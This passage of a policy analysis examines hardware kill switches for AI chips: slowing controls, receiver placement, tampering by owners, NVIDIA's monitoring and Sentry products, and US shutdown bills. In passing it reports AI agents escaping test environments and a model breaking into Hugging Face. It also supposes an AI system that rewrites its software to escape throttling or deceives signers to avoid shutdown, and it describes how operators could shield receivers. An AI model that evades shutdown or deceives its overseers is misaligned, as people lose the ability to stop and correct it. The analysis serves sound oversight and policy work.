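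| Fewer L2 cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 3.5–5 microseconds |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | None | 3.5 microseconds |

A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. No single control slows both phases by much, so a switch would need the longer cache delay and at least one of the other controls. All four controls together add about 26,000 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, that is under a million transistors, compared with the A100's 54 billion.

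Each control switches on within one clock cycle, and performance then takes 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle at its new level. Shrinking the cache takes longest because data already in the closed-off part stays usable until new data replaces it. The A100 runs at 1,410 million cycles per second, so 80,000 cycles take 57 microseconds (the paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds is an error). These delays hardly matter because the broadcast may take half a minute to arrive.

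The controls do much less harm to other kinds of work. The engineers tried them on six programs for scientific computing, format conversion and graphics, and only one, a physics simulation that relies on shared memory, slowed down substantially. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything. Lowering the chip's clock speeds was also effective, and GPUs already have circuits for this, but it affects a wider range of programs.

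An AI system that noticed the slowdown could try to rewrite its software to suit the reduced hardware. The engineers expect this to help little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the resources available. The system could also switch to a smaller model, which the engineers count as a success because a smaller model is less capable.

Nobody has built these controls in silicon. The engineers used a real A100 only to choose representative calculations, and they estimated the effect on three complete language models by adding up simulated parts. They did not simulate training or many chips working together. Training uses large matrix multiplications similar to those in prefill, so the controls that work on prefill would probably slow training too. The study also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's hardware and that a trusted trigger reaches the controls, which are the hardest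 conditions for a broadcast switch to meet. It accepts that an AI system or a hostile person may try to block a trigger from outside.

### How much slowing is enough

An owner could make up for an 80% cut in chip speed by using five times as many chips, so the cut would only delay them. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, slowing every AI chip in the world to a fifth of its speed would return total capacity to its level about 16 months earlier. The RAND scheme that cuts chips to 1% of their performance would take it back almost four years. The commercial idea is not new, and the RAND report compares its scheme to Intel On Demand, which keeps some features of a processor locked until the customer has a licence.

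Slowing chips is most useful when the authority only suspects a problem. A three-bit field in the message could select one of eight speeds, from full speed to a halt, and the authority could lower the speed as the evidence grew.

Slowing chips before halting them could also ease the trade-off in a permission design between stopping quickly and avoiding false shutdowns. Suppose permissions last a day, and a chip without a new one drops to a fifth of its speed for six days before it halts. After a decision to stop, the chip can do at most 2.2 days' worth of full-speed work (one day, plus six at a fifth), compared with seven under ordinary weekly permissions. Either chip can go a week without a signal before it halts. However, any loss of signal longer than a day slows every chip that relies on it.

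A more selective approach is to restrict the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. The group could run a model and send out its answers, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would suit a pause in training but would not stop a dangerous system that was already trained. It may also become less effective, because start-ups have, according to Ansari, trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

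### Where the receiver would sit

The receiver's antenna has to be a few centimetres long, and a metal cooling plate usually covers the top of an AI chip, so the antenna has to go elsewhere and connect to the chip by wire. The table assumes eight chips per circuit board or server, or 72 per rack.

| Place for the receiver and antenna | Receivers for 10,000 chips | Reception | What connects it to the chip |
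|---|---|---|---|
| In the chip's own package | 10,000 | Very poor, under the cooling plate | Nothing outside the package |
| On the circuit board | 1,250 | Poor, inside the server case | A short track on the board |
| On the server, with the antenna outside the case | 1,250 | Better | A cable into the case |
| On the rack | 139 | Better | A cable to each server |
| On the roof | One or a few | Good | Long cables through the building |

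Placing the receiver farther from the chip improves reception, but the longer connection between them is easier to interfere with. For a stop signal, a receiver on the circuit board is probably the best compromise, if the transmitter is a mast strong enough to reach it. Under a permission design, in which chips need a signal to keep running, a roof antenna would be enough.

The connection between the receiver and the chip is the weak point because an operator can reach it without opening the chip. If the receiver checked the signature and then sent the chip a "run" or "stop" voltage, an operator could supply the "run" voltage from another source. The connection should therefore carry the complete signed message, and the chip should check the signature. An operator could then block or delay a message but could not forge one.

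The chip could also detect a cut wire. The manufacturer would give the receiver and the chip a shared secret key, which the receiver would use to send the chip a short confirmation every second. If the confirmations stopped, the chip would halt. This would not stop an operator from wrapping the receiver's antenna in metal, because the receiver would keep sending confirmations. Only a permission design deals with that. Pairing receivers with chips would also complicate repairs, because staff would need a way to pair a replacement receiver with the chip.

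### Owners who tamper with their chips

An owner who has the chip for years can try to defeat the switch inside it. Ansari divides possible attackers into three groups:

- Commercial companies that want to avoid a rule would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or in the way the chip checks its licence. Signed firmware and similar protections, which some AI chips already have, can deal with much of this.
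- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware with commercially available equipment, though only on selected chips.
- States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips. Doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive even for them, so Ansari thinks the more serious threat is that a state secretly changes the design or the manufacturing process, which would affect every chip in a production run.

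The security features in today's chips were not designed for a kill switch. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory and checks at startup that its firmware is genuine. These features protect cloud customers from one another, but according to the RAND report that Ansari cites, they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

One advantage of a receive-only switch is that the chip only checks signatures, so it holds no secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify such a key as the main weak point of a chip that proves its location, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. To defeat a receive-only switch, an attacker would have to change how the chip behaves, separately for each chip.

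Designers can make that harder by putting the check inside the chip, repeating it in many places, or sealing it in an enclosure that detects intrusion. These protections take up space, and Ansari thinks the size Petrie allows for each security block seems to leave little room for resisting electrical attacks as well. If the protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%, which still seems acceptable.

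Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. For companies and private groups, getting round the switch only has to cost more than obeying it. For states, tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections. That standard suits a treaty whose members might cheat slowly over several years, but it is less suitable for an emergency, because finding evidence that someone disabled the switch does not stop the chips.

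### What operators can install today

No AI chip on sale is known to have a broadcast switch. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, says its GPUs have no kill switch, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes it as denying that any "remote actor" can disable them. NVIDIA does offer two related products.

Fleet Intelligence is free monitoring software. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends data on power use, temperature and faults to an online service run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA announced the service as optional and stressed that the program is read-only, so it cannot change a GPU's settings. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can also check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. According to NVIDIA, the GPU signs a set of measurements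 with its own key, and a server compares them with the expected values once a day or on request.

Chips cannot reply to a broadcast stop signal, but the authority could partly make up for this by checking the monitoring data to see which chips had stopped. However, an operator who wanted to hide something could remove the monitoring program, and the authority could not tell the missing data from a successful shutdown. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date. The purpose is to detect smuggling, not to stop chips.

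Sentry, the other product, can block an AI agent. It is part of a safety platform that NVIDIA (2026) launched on 28 September, after several AI companies had reported agents breaking out of test environments. It runs on the BlueField-4, a networking card with its own processor. The agent's software runs on the server's main processor, and in NVIDIA's newest systems it can reach its AI model only through this card. NVIDIA (2026) explains in a technical account from October that Sentry inspects each request on the way and can contain an agent within milliseconds. Sentry also examines the memory the agent is running in, so it does not have to rely on the agent's own reports.

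Nvidia's Sentry cuts an AI agent off from its model but does not shut down the GPUs. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina) describes it as a safety net and not a universal off switch, though the headline suggests more. The operator sets Sentry's rules and controls the card, so Sentry is useful against an agent that has escaped its owner's control but of little use against an owner who wants the agent to continue.

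Sentry shows that a manufacturer can put an independent processor on a path that the main software cannot avoid, and sell it in ordinary servers. A later version of the networking card might include a broadcast receiver and block that path when a stop signal arrived. But an operator can replace a networking card far more easily than a circuit inside a GPU.

### From design to most of the world's chips

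Ansari's review of April 2026 rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms are already in use or have a working prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. None of the 20 is a broadcast receiver, but several would be part of such a switch or support it.

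| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Compliance records from a flexHEG supervisor | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

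Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that measures a chip's use, which needs circuits similar to those of a kill switch. Putting that hardware into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. If work on a switch began now, in December 2026, and took as long to develop, the first equipped chips would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Sales starting in January 2029 are therefore possible but slightly optimistic.

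How quickly the switch then spread would depend mainly on chip sales. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, some still under construction, have computing capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier estimate of just over 15 million. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

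If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of chips will also grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 15.6-fold between January 2029 and January 2032. Chips from before 2029 would then make up 6% of the total, and the switch would cover the other 94% if every new chip had one.

The result also depends on how long chips last, and nobody seems to have published a firm figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says only that the chips OpenAI rents stay in use for several years. The table therefore compares chips that are never retired with chips that are retired after five years.

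| Assumption | Covered by January 2032, no retirements | Covered by January 2032, five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 94% | 95% |
| The same, but the switch arrives a year late | 84% | 85% |
| Sales level off in January 2029 | 73% | 77% |
| Sales level off in January 2027 | 49% | 60% |
| Sales keep growing, but only chips in the US have the switch | 67% | 68% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate, reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. NVIDIA's cooperation alone would not be enough, because Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A rule is easier to enforce while only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips, but Ansari warns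 that this may change before the technology is ready.

Voluntary adoption would probably be much slower. NVIDIA introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025. Although the software is free and operators can remove it, it now covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if each GPU did the work of three H100s, together they would make up less than 1% of the world's AI computing power.

Even if a high percentage of chips had the switch, many would still lack it. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 6% without the switch in 2032 would amount to more than 400 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the world's total in July 2026. Growth may well slow before then, but old chips would then make up a larger share of the total. A determined operator would choose chips without the switch, and buyers who disliked it could stock up before 2029 or keep old chips running beyond their normal life.

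Engineers could add a switch to some old chips. Scher and Thiergart think that one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Somebody would have to find out where the chips were and then visit every data centre. Without this work, the last chips lacking a switch would go out of use at the end of 2033, assuming that chips last five years.

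## Who could be trusted to send the signal: laws, proposals and objections

Few buyers would pay for a chip that somebody else can stop, so a switch would probably need a law requiring manufacturers to fit it and specifying who may use it. The main US shutdown proposals do neither. They would let a government send orders to AI companies, so they rely on the chain of people that a broadcast switch is meant to bypass.

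### Orders to companies

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its model had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about three weeks on 100,000 chips. Its duties apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

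These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The bill counts an incident as serious if the system does any of the following outside a structured test:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
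- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that such an incident has occurred. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. It can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

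A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after an opportunity for a hearing. The larger penalty equals about 15 days of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but less than four hours of revenue for one that earns $50 billion. A very large company might therefore choose to pay the penalty for a few days rather than comply immediately.

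The bill would do little about the hacking agent in Colgan and colleagues' example. The mid-sized firm that ran the agent would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, and the original developer had no control over the adapted version. The bill might not have applied to OpenAI's break-in in July either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that the company had not released.

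In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House from January.

The US government has already caused a company to take AI models offline, though it had ordered only a partial restriction. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department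 lifted the controls later that month. Because Anthropic cooperated, the order required no special chip. A broadcast that cannot single out the dangerous system would cut off people it was not aimed at, as this suspension did, but on a larger scale.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using. The new proposals include requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

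In November, Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor would have to turn the recommendations into law. SB 1047 came closest to addressing the hardware because it covered computing clusters, but it relied on the operator to carry out the shutdown.

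### A chip law that disclaims kill switches

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chip smugglers. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism that verifies whether an AI chip sent abroad has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check in which the chip answers messages from a server at a known place.

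The text adds that nothing in it directs the department to:

- require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area)
- require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware
- cover chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

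A broadcast switch would need nearly everything on that list. It is a kill switch, it needs a receiver in the hardware, and it would have to cover American data centres.

*The Chip Security Act*, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in support of the bill, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The bill states only that it does not direct the department to require one, which would not stop a manufacturer from fitting one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law.

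Critics suspect that the bill could lead to a kill switch later. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would have the government assess further mechanisms that might slow a chip down or disable it. Huizenga's June text still requires reviews of possible "enhancements", but does not list a kill switch as one. The first review could take two years, and the department would then have up to two more to make an enhancement compulsory. If the act became law at the end of 2026, an enhancement might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

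The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The 2027 defence bill, which lawmakers tabled in December, takes language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

The Chip Security Act's inspection rules would be too loose for a kill switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version provides for "periodic" audits, but inspections need to be random or at very short notice so that nobody can move anything before the auditors arrive. An operator that had wrapped its receivers in metal to block the signal could also unwrap them before an audit it knew was coming.

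The industry's claims about feasibility also need checking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Even if Foster is right, tracking a chip with software is much easier than adding a receiver and a protected halting circuit.

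### NVIDIA's objections

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any remote switch in its chips would create a single point of failure, be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and damage trust in US technology. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it would lose sales if customers disliked the switch, but several of its points are hard to answer.

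A broadcast switch would give all the chips a way to fail at once. Using separate keys for each batch and requiring several signers would help against stolen keys. However, the batches would share a circuit design, so a flaw in the part that checks signatures could affect all of them. NVIDIA mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that companies and governments hurried to fix. An update could not fix a circuit wired permanently into a chip.

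Supporters of a switch could reply that the industry already accepts a similar risk. Chips such as the H100 accept firmware signed by the manufacturer, so anyone who stole the signing key could sign harmful firmware that the chips would accept. But owners choose when to install firmware and can try it on a few machines first. A stop signal has to work immediately and without the owner's consent, so owners could take neither precaution.

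The risk from hackers depends on what the switch can do. Most backdoors let an intruder read or change data. A receive-only switch would accept a few signed commands and send nothing out, so someone who stole the key could halt chips but could not use the switch to copy the models on them. A hostile state might only want to halt a rival's chips, though, and the Viasat attack showed that an intruder can send harmful commands through the genuine sender. Under a permission design, in which chips run only while they receive the signal, an attacker would have to cut off the signal to halt them.

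NVIDIA also lists the places where its GPUs work, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. The best reply is to limit the switch to data-centre chips, as Huizenga's text does for its tracking rules, so that it would not affect a scanner with its own GPU. But a hospital may also send its scans to software on rented chips in a data centre, and the halting circuit cannot distinguish that work from the planning of a cyberattack. The supercomputers on NVIDIA's list would also be exposed, because they use the same kinds of chip as AI companies do.

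An authority could exempt the buildings that hospitals and air-traffic controllers rely on, but a dangerous AI system would then have good reason to break into those buildings, and companies would lobby for their own exemptions. Without exemptions, as in Buterin's scheme, essential services would need backup systems on ordinary processors or on chips without the switch, and regulators would have to check that the backups worked.

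A mistaken shutdown of all the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents would waste $88 million an hour, at $2 per chip-hour. The loss would pass the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold for a serious incident in about 68 minutes, not counting harm to people who use the services. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order, and a law for a broadcast switch would have to specify who pays.

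### What owners would need to know

NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It objects partly to the secrecy of controls that could disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". Proponents of flexHEG, the design with a supervising processor beside the AI chip, agree with the objection to secrecy and want owners to be told which rules can shut down their chips.

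With that information, a buyer could decide whether to accept the conditions, arrange backups and take part in drills. If the manufacturer also published the circuit design, outside researchers could look for flaws before the chips went on sale. Publication would help attackers too. Digital signatures are supposed to remain secure when everyone knows how they work, but an operator planning to block a stop signal would learn which frequencies to shield against.

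Telling buyers about the switch does not mean they consent to it, though. If every advanced chip had a switch, a buyer could refuse it only by doing without advanced chips. Companies that rent chips, and patients whose hospital relies on those companies, would have even less say. An authority might also publish its rules but keep the evidence for a particular shutdown secret, for example because it came from spies. Owners would then be unable to judge whether that shutdown was justified.

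### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for encrypted telephones and the government introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. The phone sent a block of data at the start of each call to show them which key they needed.

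In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. That allows 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake blocks until one passed, then make encrypted calls that investigators could not decrypt. Few people bought the phones, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

NVIDIA says the flaws could have allowed malicious parties to tamper with the system. But the flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control, so it is a better warning about operators evading a kill switch than about hackers seizing one. It also shows how a small shortcut in a circuit's design, here a short checksum, can defeat the whole scheme.

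Clipper is an imperfect guide for two reasons. The government needed a store of secret keys that could expose people's conversations, whereas an authority with a kill switch would hold none of the chip owners' secrets. Clipper's customers could also switch to encryption software that gave the government no access, while buyers of advanced AI chips have only a few suppliers. A compulsory switch would, however, give buyers a reason to support new ones.

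Clipper's split key did little to reassure people who distrusted the US government, because both agencies holding the parts belonged to it. Other countries would object to an international switch for the same reason if all its signers answered to Washington.

### A switch held by one country

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited, among other reasons, calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It produced no public evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and published its case against kill switches a few days later. A proposal to track chips had been enough to cause trouble for NVIDIA in China, and a real switch under US control would confirm the regulator's suspicion.

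The United States could use such a switch to halt another country's AI chips before a war, or threaten to do so during a trade dispute. It could also use the switch against an American company that had displeased the government. A promise to use it only against dangerous AI would be hard to enforce, since the government controlling the switch would also decide what counted as dangerous.

Foreign governments could shield their chips against a US stop signal, but under a permission design their data centres would need Washington's approval every week. Many would probably buy chips from another country instead, as NVIDIA warns, even if those chips were slower. A single government could decide quickly, but the switch would gradually cover fewer of the foreign chips it was meant to reach.

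If several governments held the keys jointly, none of them could send a stop signal alone, but they would need other safeguards too. The country that owned the satellites could refuse to transmit a message that the others had signed. The country where engineers designed the chips could secretly add another public key and keep the matching secret key, which would give it a switch of its own. Each partner would therefore need to inspect the chip designs, test samples from the factory and have access to a transmitter. Publishing permissions on the internet as well would reduce the satellite owner's control over them.

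In Buterin's scheme, an international body that refused to sign would also stop the chips of the governments that supported it. This discourages misuse, but more for some governments than others. Most AI computing power has gone to the United States, so it would lose far more than China from a worldwide halt. A country with few AI chips would lose almost nothing, and might press a friendly body to refuse in order to damage its rivals. The rules for leaving the agreement would also matter, because a body that just left would halt everyone's chips.

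### How many signatures a shutdown should need

Each extra signature required for a stop signal makes a wrongful shutdown less likely and a missed shutdown more likely. As an illustration, suppose that signers decide independently, and that each has a 5% chance of supporting a wrongful shutdown and a 10% chance of opposing a justified one.

| Rule | Chance that a wrongful shutdown goes ahead | Chance that signers prevent a justified shutdown |
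|---|---|---|
| One signer decides alone | 5% | 10% |
| Stop signal needs both of two signers | 0.25% | 19% |
| Stop signal needs all three signers | 0.01% | 27% |
| Stop signal needs any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Permission needs all three signers | 14% | 0.1% |
| Permission needs any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Any one of three signers can prevent a shutdown if all three must sign the shutdown order, but can cause one if all three must sign permission for the chips to keep running. Buterin's rule applies to permissions, so it suits people who fear a missed shutdown more than a false one. In general, if chips need *k* signatures out of *n* to run, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will stop them. With seven signers and a requirement of five, three refusals are enough.

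Requiring two of three signers looks better on both measures than relying on one, but that depends on the signers being independent. Allied governments often share intelligence, so the same false report could mislead all of them. An AI system could also try to avoid a shutdown by deceiving two signers at once. If all three always made the same mistakes, the chances would return to 5% and 10% whatever the rule.

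The table also leaves out signers who make no decision. A government that cannot be reached in effect vetoes a stop signal, but under a permission design its silence counts as a refusal to let the chips run. The signers could issue weekly permissions automatically to prevent accidental halts, but each would then have to act in time to withhold one, and an intruder who controlled the automatic system could keep the chips running.

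### Without staff who could refuse

A kill switch that bypasses data-centre staff also removes their chance to obstruct a wrongful shutdown. Suppose a government ordered data centres to halt an opposition party's online services just before an election. Today the order would have to pass through managers, lawyers and engineers at several companies, and any of them could delay it, publicise it or refuse. With a broadcast, the staff would learn of the order only when the chips stopped.

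Staff also do useful work while carrying out an order. The AI Kill Switch Act asks DHS to consider measures that depend on staff, such as moving an essential service to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

| Stage | AI Kill Switch Act | Broadcast switch |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the order | The company's managers | The chips |
| Questioning it before it takes effect | The company can object or delay, at the risk of a fine | Only the signers and their staff can |
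| Protecting essential services | The company can move them to a backup | Backups must already be in place |
| Warning users | The company notifies them where practicable | The authority must do it, perhaps afterwards |
| Confirming the shutdown | The company reports and DHS verifies it | Inspectors check the site or its power use |
| Appealing | The company can appeal while the order is in force | The owner can appeal after the chips have stopped |

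The signing bodies could restore some of this protection. Each could require two officers to approve a shutdown, guarantee that neither would lose their job for refusing, and publish its reasons afterwards. A court could hold one of the keys, so that a judge would have to look at the evidence first. But far fewer people could refuse than if the decision were spread across dozens of companies, and the government that appointed them might be the one that wanted the shutdown.

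The authority could also limit how long a stop lasts. For example, two signers could halt chips for 24 hours, after which the chips would restart unless a larger group, including a court, had signed an extension. A mistaken worldwide halt would then waste about $2.1 billion in chip time before it ended by itself. The chips would have to reject a second 24-hour order soon after the first, or the same two signers could keep them halted indefinitely. If the larger group could not agree within a day, a dangerous system would restart along with everything else.
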